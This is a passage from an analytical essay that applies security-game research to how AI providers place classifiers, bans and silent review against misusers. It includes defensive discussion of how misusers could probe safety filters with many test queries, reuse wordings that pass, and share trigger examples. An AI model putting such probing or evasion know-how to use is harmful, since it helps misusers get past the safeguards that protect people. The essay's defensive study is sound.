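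Pita and colleagues tested anchoring in the pirate game also used to evaluate ARMOR. Across the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and players saw no draws, 5 draws, 20 draws or the exact probabilities before choosing a door. In most versions, the new strategy allowed for both anchoring and mistakes in choosing, so their effects are hard to separate. The zero-sum version is the clearest test because the allowance for mistakes makes no difference there. After 5 draws, the strategy that allowed for anchoring did significantly better than the standard one. After 20 draws or with the exact probabilities, continuing to assume the same amount of anchoring made the results worse.

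This suggests that anchoring matters much more for misusers who are new to a service than for those who test it thoroughly. But in two of the non-zero-sum versions, a strategy that assumed substantial anchoring did best even when players knew the exact probabilities.

### What planning for full knowledge costs

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, compare two defenders facing an attacker who makes *k* observations. One plans for an attacker with full knowledge, and the other somehow knows *k* and plans for exactly that. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the second defender's advantage is at most of the order of

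√( ln(*mdk*) / *k* ),

where *m* is the number of resources and *d* is the largest number of targets that one resource can cover. The total number of targets does not matter.

Planning for a fully informed attacker also guarantees that, in a zero-sum game, the defender will do at least as well as planned if the attacker knows less and chooses badly as a result.

The bound is useful only against an attacker who can make many observations. With one guard covering one target at a time, the full formula in the proof gives a maximum loss of about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

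Blum and colleagues also show that the result doesn't extend to games that are not zero-sum. They construct one in which planning for an attacker with full knowledge lowers the defender's payoff by almost 0.5, even when the attacker makes many observations. Their zero-sum result is therefore consistent with the large losses that An, Kempe and colleagues found in games that were not zero-sum. For a provider, the assumption of full observation is safest where misusers gain roughly what the provider loses. The game between a scammer who wants money and a provider that wants to prevent harm may not be close to zero-sum.

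### What each safeguard reveals

All these models let the attacker watch the defence without attacking it. Misusers learn mostly by making requests, and what they learn depends on the safeguard.

| Safeguard | What the misuser sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or classifier block | A refusal, or a notice that another model has answered | At once |
| Rate limit | A published number, or an error message | Often before the first request |
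| Ban | A closed account | Later |
| Review that leads to no action | Nothing | Never |

An attacker can sometimes see that a request has been blocked, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the model's cybersecurity and biology filters notify users when triggered, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Honest users then know why the answer is worse than they expected, but misusers also learn that their wording didn't work.

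A misuser still cannot infer the coverage from blocks alone. If a provider closely inspects 60% of harmful requests in a domain and stops 80% of those, the misuser sees 48% fail and cannot tell how many of the others the provider inspected. But the 48% failure rate is what matters for deciding where to try next.

A ban reveals even less about its cause. It may follow one request or a pattern over several weeks, and the misuser usually has to guess which. Anthropic says that some of Fable 5's defences analyse patterns of misuse retroactively. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the model's users must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, so the provider may still review a request after the model has answered it.

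Some safeguards hide from users whether they were triggered. Fable 5's original system card described limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models, for example with building training pipelines. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov complained that users would not see these limits at work and that no other model would answer instead. Someone who received a poor answer could not know whether the safeguard had weakened it or the model had done badly. The same method would make it much harder for a misuser to learn from test queries, but it would leave honest users relying on bad answers without knowing it.

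### Learning from test queries

Suppose each test query independently has a probability *c* of meeting a block. After *n* queries, the share that the misuser has seen blocked will typically differ from *c* by about

√( *c*(1 − *c*) / *n* ).

This is the standard error of a proportion. To halve it, the misuser needs four times as many queries.

The even split in the two-domain example shows how much this precision matters. Coverage of A is 0.5, and the misuser should choose A whenever its coverage is below 0.625. Suppose an observer watches only domain A, sees every inspection there, and knows the payoffs and the total amount of inspection.

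| Number of observations | Standard error | Chance of choosing the wrong domain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | Practically zero |

Someone watching an airport once a day would need almost three weeks to make 20 observations and more than 27 years to make 10,000. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, so a misuser could send 10,000 queries in two and a half minutes. Sending that many obviously harmful requests would risk a ban, but the misuser could send fewer and spread them over more time or more accounts.

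Misusers can also learn from each other. Interconnects noted that examples of what sets off Fable 5's filters were spreading online soon after its release. A newcomer can start with hundreds of other people's observations before sending any queries.

The formula works less well for very low coverage. If a provider flags 0.05% of some class of requests, 10,000 queries will produce about five flags, give or take two, so the misuser would struggle to tell 0.05% from 0.03%. But this uncertainty protects the provider very little, because either rate is too low to deter many misusers.

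A more serious limitation is that a classifier does not usually make a random choice for each request. If it scores the same exchange the same way every time, the misuser learns nothing about *c* by resending a request, because *c* is an average over many different requests. But the misuser may not need to know the average, since a wording that gets through once will probably keep working until the provider changes the classifier. The misuser has in effect seen the result of the random draw and can act on it, which the standard game rules out.

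Silent review is different because a misuser can't tell from an answer or refusal whether it took place. The misuser can only open accounts, misuse them and wait to see which ones the provider bans. If review leads to a ban for 20% of such accounts, the misuser needs 64 accounts to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, and has to wait long enough for late bans to arrive. In this respect, facing silent review is much like counting checkpoints at an airport, and the models of costly surveillance fit fairly well.

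### What providers publish

Providers openly describe the kinds of safeguards they use. OpenAI, for example, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares content with digital fingerprints of known material. A misuser can learn from such lists that a policy exists, but not how likely a given request is to fail.

Some disclosures reveal more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gave the share of harmful test cases that its safeguards caught in biology and cybersecurity, and named the model that lacked one type of classifier. Anthropic announced that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which nearly discloses the coverage of a whole domain. It has also published examples of uses that fall into each of its four classifier categories and a diagram of the "safety margin", the band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution.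 Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for other models. Neither the examples nor the diagram gives a misuser the exact boundary.

Accountability is one reason to publish. Users can't challenge a filter they don't know about, and outsiders can't judge whether a provider blocks too much or too little. The reaction to the hidden limits in Fable 5 shows how quickly secrecy can damage trust in a provider. Willison (2026) drew attention to them in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the system card appeared. Anthropic revised the card a day later, writing in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) that the previous text had described the "initial version" of these safeguards.

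Deterrence is another reason, and Kim and colleagues see it as a way to make AI oversight proactive. It requires misusers to believe that the safeguards exist. They can check claims about blocking by sending a few queries, but they can't check claims about silent review this way. A provider could therefore exaggerate how much it reviews, and misusers might reasonably doubt even an honest one. An outside auditor could help by confirming the amount of review without revealing which exchanges are reviewed.

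How much secrecy helps the provider depends on what it keeps secret. In the two-domain example, publishing the coverage of each domain does not hurt the provider if it has chosen the best split. If it has chosen the even split, a misuser who picks a domain at random expects a payoff of 2, while one who knows the coverage expects 3. Keeping coverage secret therefore mainly protects a provider that has allocated its inspection badly, although a provider can rarely be sure that it has allocated it well.

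Details that help someone get a particular request through are much more sensitive. These include the classifier's exact threshold, the wording that triggers it and the rule for sending exchanges to reviewers. Publishing them would spare a misuser thousands of test queries, and would add little accountability beyond what error rates and a working appeals process can provide. Block notices are a harder case because they inform both honest users and misusers. A provider can reasonably name the domain that caused the block and leave out the score and the words responsible. An honest biologist then knows to appeal or use another model, while a misuser still has to find out by trial and error what to change.

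## Attackers who do not choose optimally

An attacker who knows how well every domain is defended can still pick the wrong one, because people misjudge odds, copy a friend or stick with what worked last time. In the standard security game, attackers never make such mistakes. Some researchers have replaced that assumption with a model of how people choose, while others plan for mistakes without trying to predict them.

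### Quantal response

Under quantal response, an attacker chooses target *i* with probability

*qᵢ* = exp(λ*Uᵢ*) / [exp(λ*U₁*) + exp(λ*U₂*) + … ],

where *Uᵢ* is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, and λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow the payoffs. If λ is zero, the attacker picks at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more and more certain to pick the best target. Only differences in payoff matter, and each extra point multiplies a target's odds by *e*^λ.

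With an even split of inspection in the two-domain example, the misuser expects 3 from domain A and 1 from domain B.

| λ | Share of misusers choosing A | Provider's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.46 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 2.91 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 3.00 |

The provider can gain only a little from misusers' mistakes here. Its best split against perfectly rational misusers (0.625 for A) limits the loss to 1.75 whichever domain they choose. If λ is 0.5, raising coverage of A to about 0.66 lowers the loss to 1.72. But if the misusers are in fact perfectly rational, they will all choose B, and the loss with that split will be 1.94.

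Mistakes matter much more when the two sides value targets differently. In the earlier example with four targets and two resources, the defender's expected payoff was −0.5 only because the attacker, for whom all four targets were worth zero, broke the tie by choosing target 1. A plan that relies on such a helpful tie-break is quite fragile. A quantal-response attacker would choose each target a quarter of the time, whatever the value of λ, and the defender's expected payoff would fall to about −2.08. Moving 0.13 of coverage from target 1 to target 4, where an attack does the most damage, improves this to about −1.49 if λ is 0.5.

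### How PROTECT set λ

PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol system in Boston, was the first deployed security game to use quantal response. Its designers had no record of past attacks from which to estimate λ. An and colleagues explain how they chose a value:

1. They tried different values on the payoffs for Boston. At 0.5 the attacker chose almost at random, and at 4 the attacks were concentrated on a single target.
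2. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested allowing for a broad range, so the designers used everything from 0.5 to 4.
3. For each candidate value, they computed the best patrol plan and scored it against attackers whose true λ was equally likely to be anywhere in that range.
4. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average score.

The value 1.5 is therefore a compromise between nearly random and nearly perfect attackers, not a measurement of how terrorists choose.

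In simulations by Shieh and colleagues, the PROTECT plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the range from 0.5 to 4. Its advantage grew when they changed each target's coverage at random by up to 0.1 or 0.2, as might happen when a crew is called away. The PROTECT plan usually has only one worst target for the defender, while the plan for a rational attacker has several that are equally bad, so there is a good chance that at least one of them will lose coverage.

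These simulations show that the plan still works well when its value of λ is wrong, which is useful because nobody knows the right one. But every simulated attacker followed quantal response, so the simulations provide no evidence that real attackers do. Because Boston's game was zero-sum, a perfectly rational attacker would do at least as much damage under the PROTECT plan as under the plan it was compared with.

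The value λ = 1.5 also depends on the units used for payoffs. In PROTECT, the attacker's payoffs run from −5 to 10. If a provider measured the same two-domain payoffs in units ten times larger, 3 and 1 would become 0.3 and 0.1, and with λ = 1.5 the predicted share of misusers choosing A would fall from 95% to 57%. The provider would need λ = 15 to predict 95% again. Someone who borrows λ from another system without converting it is making an arbitrary guess about the attackers.

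### Behaviour models against robust planning

Most of the evidence on how people choose targets comes from online games much like the pirate game used to evaluate ARMOR, with three guards and eight targets. Players see the coverage and payoffs before they choose. An and colleagues tested seven sets of payoffs, with 40 players responding to each plan. Plans based on quantal response scored higher than plans for a perfectly rational attacker in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

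*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method called MATCH, which needs no model of attacker behaviour. For each point the attacker gives up by choosing a worse target, the defender may lose at most β points compared with what it expected. Setting β to zero gives maximin, the plan that makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible, and a very large β gives the ordinary Stackelberg plan. In the four-target example, an attacker who switches from target 1 to target 4 gives up nothing, while the defender loses more than 4 points, so that plan breaks MATCH's limit for any β. In a zero-sum game, MATCH changes nothing, because the defender gains whatever the attacker loses by a mistake.

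Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 104 sets of payoffs, using 363 players. They chose 100 of these sets to range from ones where the two methods gave similar plans to ones where the plans were very different. With β simply set to 1, MATCH did as well as quantal response or better in over 90% of the sets, even though researchers had fitted quantal response's parameter to data.

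Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that the problem was the assumption that people calculate expected payoffs at all. Their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), gives each target the score

*w₁* × coverage + *w₂* × reward + *w₃* × penalty,

and uses this score in the quantal response formula instead of the expected payoff. From 33 players they estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore put players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. This is strange by the standards of expected value, since extra coverage ought to matter more when more is at stake. But the model fitted players' choices in 51% of 100 new payoff sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

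The two models can disagree considerably. With the best split in the two-domain example, both domains are worth 1.75 to a misuser, so quantal response predicts that half of misusers will choose each. SUQR with these weights predicts that only 27% will choose A, because its higher coverage puts them off more than its higher reward attracts them.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested plans based on SUQR against MATCH in 22 payoff sets. The table shows the number of sets in which one method was significantly better.

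| Players and game | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat better than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. If two targets differed by 2 points in payoff, the experts would choose the better one 86% of the time and the online workers 82%. Even against the experts, SUQR plans beat plans that assumed a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets, significantly in 19.

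SUQR's lead over MATCH was smaller than it appears in the first row. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same subjective scores and a better value of β, SUQR was significantly better in only five sets and worse in three. Much of SUQR's advantage evidently came from describing the players' preferences more accurately. A planner with good data on the attackers should use it, but a planner without such data can learn little from this result.

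### Attackers who return

A misuser whose request succeeds will probably try something similar next time. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues studied this kind of learning in 2015 with online workers who played poachers. In each of five rounds, players placed a snare in one of 25 squares of a park guarded by nine rangers. A full set of five rounds took a little over two weeks on average, and about 38 players completed each set. Everyone faced a maximin patrol plan in the first round. After each round, the researchers refitted the model they were testing and used it to plan the next round's patrols.

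Most of the models did badly in the second round. On one map, a version of SUQR scored −5.26, while maximin scored −0.18. This was due less to the number of players than to the narrow range of situations they had faced, since the first plan had used only a few levels of coverage. An early attempt to fit SUQR produced a positive weight on coverage, implying that rangers attracted poachers. The best response to such poachers would be to guard the same squares every time and leave the others open. Kar and colleagues corrected this error by allowing for how people perceive probabilities. Their players treated low and medium probabilities as lower than they were and high ones as higher. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, predicts the opposite. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports a pattern that contradicts this prediction.

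SHARP, the model that won, also takes the attackers' past results into account. It treats a type of target as more attractive if attacks on it have succeeded and less attractive if they have failed, but gives this adjustment little weight in early rounds. The idea came from the players' behaviour, as about 75% of those who had succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Learning may not explain all of this gap, because players who prefer lightly guarded squares succeed more often and also keep choosing them.

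SHARP did better than the other models and maximin in every round after the first. On the map where SUQR scored −5.26, though, SHARP scored −0.10, only slightly better than maximin. Only one other model overtook maximin on total score within five rounds.

These results favour starting with a cautious plan and moving later to a fitted model of attacker behaviour. A provider returns to something like the first round whenever it launches an AI model with new abilities or changes its safeguards, because the old data come from a different situation.

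These rankings may not hold well outside the laboratory, because the players knew the exact coverage and payoffs and risked a few dollars at most. SUQR's advantage over MATCH was smaller in the test with intelligence experts, which was the closest these experiments came to real attackers. PAWS began with a version of SUQR but later became mainly a prediction system. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier work on behaviour models relied on unrealistically large training datasets. *Monotonic Maximin* proposes a middle course, assuming only that an attacker is at least as likely to choose a better target as a worse one. This seems a reasonable assumption about misusers, provided that the defender knows which targets they consider better.

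### Who misuses AI systems

OpenAI's threat reports describe several kinds of organised misuser with very different aims. Fraud groups, for example, want money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts into ChatGPT. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to belong to deceptive employment schemes involving IT workers.

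Other groups want to influence politics. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One generated comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

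The two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 were more serious. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, and they were the first campaigns it had reported that it considered high-impact. Antoniuk (2026) describes both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know who employed them. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. They also generated batches of social media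 comments, which attracted little attention.

The operators may have posted comments for reasons other than reaching many people. OpenAI found that placing stories in established media reached more people than using fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). But the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and someone who has to report activity every week may benefit from comments that nobody reads. A provider that scores such choices by their effect on public opinion will find a low λ, as if the operators were making the mistakes that quantal response describes, even if they are pursuing their own interests quite efficiently.

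Opportunists, who try something once or twice out of curiosity or on impulse, hardly appear in these case studies, but they may still be a large share of misusers. Anthropic has banned millions of accounts, though not all for misuse, while OpenAI has published only dozens of cases. The case studies therefore cannot be used to estimate what proportion of misusers belongs to each group.

### The misusers nobody catches

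Threat reports describe misusers whom a provider has caught, and careless ones are easier to catch. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and the provider detects half of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. It will find 50 careless groups and five careful ones, so 91% of the groups it knows about will be careless, although the true share is 50%. An estimate of λ based on these groups would be too low.

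The October campaigns may well have been caught partly because of such carelessness. Both groups used VPNs to hide their location, but the Russians wrote mainly in Russian and the Iranians mainly in Persian. A group that wrote only in English might have been harder to trace.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. A foreign influence campaign makes a more interesting report than a thousand people who each tried to write one scam email, so published cases probably make the average misuser look more organised than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, but we have no good reason to expect them to cancel out.

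A provider that catches a group may still see only part of what the group does. OpenAI says threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages. A group that sends ChatGPT only simple requests may be unskilled, or it may be doing the difficult work elsewhere.

### Automation and shared techniques

Automation could bring weak attackers closer to optimal choice. A program can try many requests, record which ones succeed and switch to the best option, without the boredom or counting errors that affect people. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one influence operation asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. A similar group could plausibly automate its tests of a provider's safeguards.

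Sharing information can have a similar effect, since a beginner can copy a technique from a forum without understanding why it works. With an even split in the two-domain example, misusers with λ = 0.5 choose the better domain 73% of the time. If 21 of them made independent choices and then all followed the majority, they would be right about 99% of the time. The group would behave like a single misuser with a λ of about 2.2, even though none of its members had become better at choosing.

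On the other hand, the known cases of automation mostly involve doing more of the same work. OpenAI's October 2025 report, as quoted by CyberScoop, found that the groups OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working. The operators in the June 2026 case automated logins and data formatting, which makes a campaign larger without improving its choice of target. Copying can also spread mistakes. The 21 misusers above gain from comparing notes only because their errors are independent, whereas people who follow the same popular post will all be wrong if it is out of date. A widely shared technique is also easier for the provider to discover and block.

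Automation probably improves some of a misuser's choices much more than others. A misuser learns at once whether a request got an answer, so even a simple program can find the wording that works best. Misusers learn the results of silent review late, if at all, and a scammer may need weeks to learn whether one kind of fraud pays better than another. A provider should therefore expect misusers to choose nearly optimally against a classifier that blocks requests immediately, but to make more mistakes when choosing between domains or trying to avoid human review.

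### Planning for a mixture of misusers

A provider faces all these types at once and usually cannot tell which one is behind a request. Some behaviour models allow for this. Bayesian SUQR represents a mixed population by learning a separate set of weights for each recorded attack. Robust SUQR, which researchers have applied to fisheries protection, instead optimises the defence against whichever of the attackers seen so far would do the most damage.

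In the two-domain example, the best split of monitoring can change with the mix of misusers. Suppose some misusers choose a domain at random, some choose optimally, and others, such as scammers, want help only in domain B and go there regardless of coverage.

| Who makes the attempts | Best coverage of A | Provider's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All choose optimally | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| 50% random, 50% optimal | 0.625 | 1.75 |
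| 90% random, 10% optimal | 1 | 1.30 |
| 80% want only B, 20% optimal | 0 | 0 |

Random misusers do not respond to coverage, so against them the provider does best by inspecting only A, where each unit of coverage prevents more harm. But this leaves B open to the misusers who choose optimally. The standard split remains best unless more than 75% of attempts are random, in which case the provider should inspect only A. The change is abrupt because the example has only two domains and its misusers are either completely random or perfectly rational.

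The shares refer to attempts, so a few persistent misusers can change which split is best. If 90% of misusers choose at random but the other 10% each make five times as many attempts, only 64% of attempts are random and the standard split is best again.

Random mistakes and strong preferences both make misusers less responsive to coverage, but random mistakes shift inspection towards A, while the last row shows that scammers who want only B shift it towards B. A provider therefore gains more from learning what its misusers want than from estimating a single λ for all of them.

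If the provider cannot learn either, planning for optimal choice is safer. When 90% of attempts are random, the provider loses 0.45 more with the standard split than with the best one. If it guards only A because it believes that most misusers choose at random, but they choose optimally, it loses 4 instead of 1.75.

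## When randomizing the defence helps

The best split against misusers who choose optimally covers 62.5% of domain A and 37.5% of domain B. The provider still has to decide which requests make up those shares, and a security game assumes that it draws them at random. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The defender cannot cover everything.
2. Attackers can adapt to a fixed pattern.
3. Attackers cannot see the draw before they act.
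4. A failed attempt costs the attacker something.

An and colleagues justify randomizing Coast Guard patrols by pointing to scarce boats and watchful attackers. In their basic game, the follower has to choose before the leader randomly draws an action. The consequences of failure are easy to overlook at a port, because a terrorist whom the police catch rarely gets a second attempt.

### Removing each premise

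Randomizing helps only when the provider has too little monitoring to cover everything. With two units of close inspection, the provider in the two-domain example covers both domains completely, and a misuser loses 2 in either. Providers can already run their cheapest classifiers on everything, so they only need to randomize the more expensive checks.

If misusers did not adapt, the provider should always inspect where doing so prevents the most harm, as it should against accidental errors. The trials with drunk drivers in India and fish sellers in Chile suggest that many offenders do adapt, often within weeks. Even if they didn't, a few random inspections would help the provider estimate how much misuse occurs in places it normally ignores. This can take far fewer inspections than deterrence requires.

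Randomizing hurts the provider if the misuser can see the draw. It is just as harmful if a block carries no penalty and every request gets a fresh draw. In the two-domain example, the misuser could then repeat a request in A until it gets through and collect the full 8. In both cases, the provider would do better to inspect A every time.

### Random checks, random decisions, variety and secrecy

Several different practices can make a defence look unpredictable.

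| Practice | Example | How a misuser can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of where to look | Reviewers read a random 2% of exchanges | Send fewer harmful requests |
| Random noise in a decision | A classifier blocks the same request only some of the time | Repeat the request |
| Variety | Close inspection moves between domains in a fixed order | Learn the order |
| Secrecy | The provider uses a fixed threshold and does not publish it | Find it by trial and error |

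When a misuser makes repeated attempts, random review becomes more likely to catch them, but random blocking becomes more likely to let a harmful request through. Suppose reviewers read 2% of exchanges, chosen independently, and ban any account where they find misuse. If an account sends 100 harmful requests, there is an 87% chance that the reviewers read at least one. Now suppose that a classifier blocks each harmful request with a probability of 98%, again independently. After 100 attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one has got through, and the misuser may need only one answer.

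This comparison slightly overstates the value of random review. Reviewers have to recognise the misuse when they read it, and on average the first harmful exchange they read will be the account's 50th. The misuser may already have received useful answers in many of those exchanges.

A provider can keep its classifier's scores fixed and randomize only which exchanges its staff read. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) similarly separates learning what attackers prefer from deciding how to act on that with limited resources.

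Varying the defence without randomizing it offers much less protection, because an attacker can learn a fixed rotation like the one the Los Angeles airport police used before ARMOR.

Keeping a classifier secret can work well until people work out which one is in use. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared secrecy with randomness in simulations of people who alter their details to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. One defender used a single hidden classifier. Another announced a random mixture of two classifiers and drew one for each decision. On a dataset about credit card fraud, the hidden classifier initially did at least as well as the mixture. Once the simulated applicants had pooled about 100 decisions, they could identify the hidden classifier even though 5% of their reports were wrong, and it then did worse than the mixture.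 The mixture held up better because applicants who knew the probabilities still could not predict which classifier would be drawn next.

### Correlated inspections

Two schedules can give every target the same coverage and still differ in how much they reveal. Suppose a defender has two guards for four equally valuable targets. One schedule is to toss a coin and guard either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Another is to draw one of the six possible pairs with equal probability and guard that pair. The attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, and then must attack one of the other three.

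| | Coin toss between two pairs | Equal draw from six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coverage of target 2 when target 1 has a guard | 1 | 1/3 |
| Coverage of target 3 when target 1 has a guard | 0 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 100% | 50% |

With the coin toss, an attacker who looks at target 1 learns where both guards are. With the six pairs, the attacker learns how many guards cover the other three targets, but not which targets they cover. When target 1 has a guard, only one guard is left for the other three, so an attacker who can wait for such a day will succeed two times in three.

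*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a defender who always uses every guard cannot avoid such correlation entirely. In the paper's example, two rangers protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, using a mix of three schedules. A poacher who watches a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

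Their remedy is to compute the best coverage in the usual way and then, among all the mixed strategies that produce this coverage, choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. If the possible allocations have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, their entropy in bits is

−(*p₁* log₂ *p₁* + *p₂* log₂ *p₂* + … ).

The coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and the equal draw from six pairs has about 2.58 bits, the maximum for any schedule with two guards and four targets.

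Standard algorithms tend to produce low-entropy strategies because they mix only a few allocations to save computing time. In simulated air marshal games with 100 flights, the usual algorithm used 53 different allocations on average, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different ones in 100,000 draws. Finding the maximum-entropy strategy is intractable in general, but Xu and colleagues devised fast methods for marshals who fly round trips and for patrols with only a few teams.

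In their simulations with two patrollers and nine areas, the method kept an attacker who could see six areas at the start from gaining much more than one who could see none. They also compared it with a strategy designed for an attacker who watches one particular target. That strategy did better when the defender knew which target the attacker was watching, but worse when the defender was mistaken or the attacker had planted false information. All these tests used random zero-sum games, in which leaks can only hurt the defender. When the two sides value targets differently, letting the attacker see something can sometimes help the defender.

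A provider can easily avoid most correlation between which exchanges are reviewed, because reviewers do not have to travel from one exchange to the next. If it draws 1,000 of 100,000 flagged exchanges at random, learning that one exchange is in the sample lowers the chance that any other is included from 1% to 0.999%. The selections become correlated again if reviewers spend each day on a single domain, since anyone who finds out that they are reading biology requests then knows that no one is reviewing cybersecurity requests that day.

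### Random mixtures of classifiers

A provider could also train two classifiers and randomly choose one for each exchange. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied when this helps and proved that if a defender can efficiently train a classifier, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently copy it. An attacker can copy a random mixture of classifiers only imperfectly.

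In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that gets past one of the two classifiers. If the defender happens to use the other one, the attack succeeds with a probability of 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. The defender does best to use each of them half the time, whatever their accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with a probability of

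1 − Δ/2.

If the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, the attack succeeds 90% of the time instead of always. Accurate classifiers can't disagree that often. Two that are each wrong on 5% of inputs disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw a similar effect in tests on spam filters. Randomizing made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters trained on more data, probably because they became more alike.

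They found that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks such as mass spam. A scammer who sends thousands of routine requests is closer to the spammer, while a misuser who keeps rewording one dangerous request is closer to their targeted attacker.

Mixing classifiers can help when different attacks defeat different classifiers. Suppose one wording gets past classifier X and another gets past classifier Y, but no wording gets past both. If the provider picks X or Y at random, either wording works only half the time. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that a mixture can beat the best single classifier in the set only if cases like this are common enough. In one of their examples, the best classifier of a simple type has an error rate of 1/3 under attack,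 while an equal mixture of two such classifiers has a rate of 1/4.

The provider could instead run both X and Y and block whatever either one flags, which would stop both wordings. For yes-or-no decisions, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some fixed combination of the classifiers always does at least as well as the random mixture. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one, but it makes different assumptions about the attacker and about which fixed classifiers the defender may use. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) finds that randomization can help a great deal in some problems with more than two labels, but a decision to flag or not to flag has only two.

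Mixtures built with existing methods have also proved more vulnerable in practice than their designers claimed, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

However, running both classifiers can raise the false-positive rate. If X and Y each flag a different 1% of harmless exchanges, blocking whatever either one flags raises the rate to 2%, while choosing between them at random keeps it at 1%. Mixing is therefore most useful to a provider that cannot accept more false positives or cannot afford to run both. A provider can also mix several thresholds of one classifier. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý and colleagues, 2014), this lowered a detector's expected costs.

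A mixture may also deter misusers from trying at all. Suppose a successful request is worth 2 to a misuser, and preparing one that gets past a particular classifier takes effort equivalent to 1.5. Against a single known classifier, the attempt is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Against an equal mixture of two classifiers, it has half the chance of success, so it is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the misuser gives up. If the effort were equivalent to 3, nobody would try in either case. If preparation took almost no effort, a misuser could look for a request that gets past both classifiers.

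Geary and Gouk found that mixtures helped only when cheating was moderately hard. At the level of difficulty where mixing helped most, a mixture of two decision trees was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree on three datasets, and using more than two trees added little. Misusers of AI systems can reword a prompt with almost no effort, so cheating is probably too easy for many of them for mixing to help. Geary and Gouk's model also gives each person only one decision, whereas a misuser can try again.

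### Repetition and fixed draws

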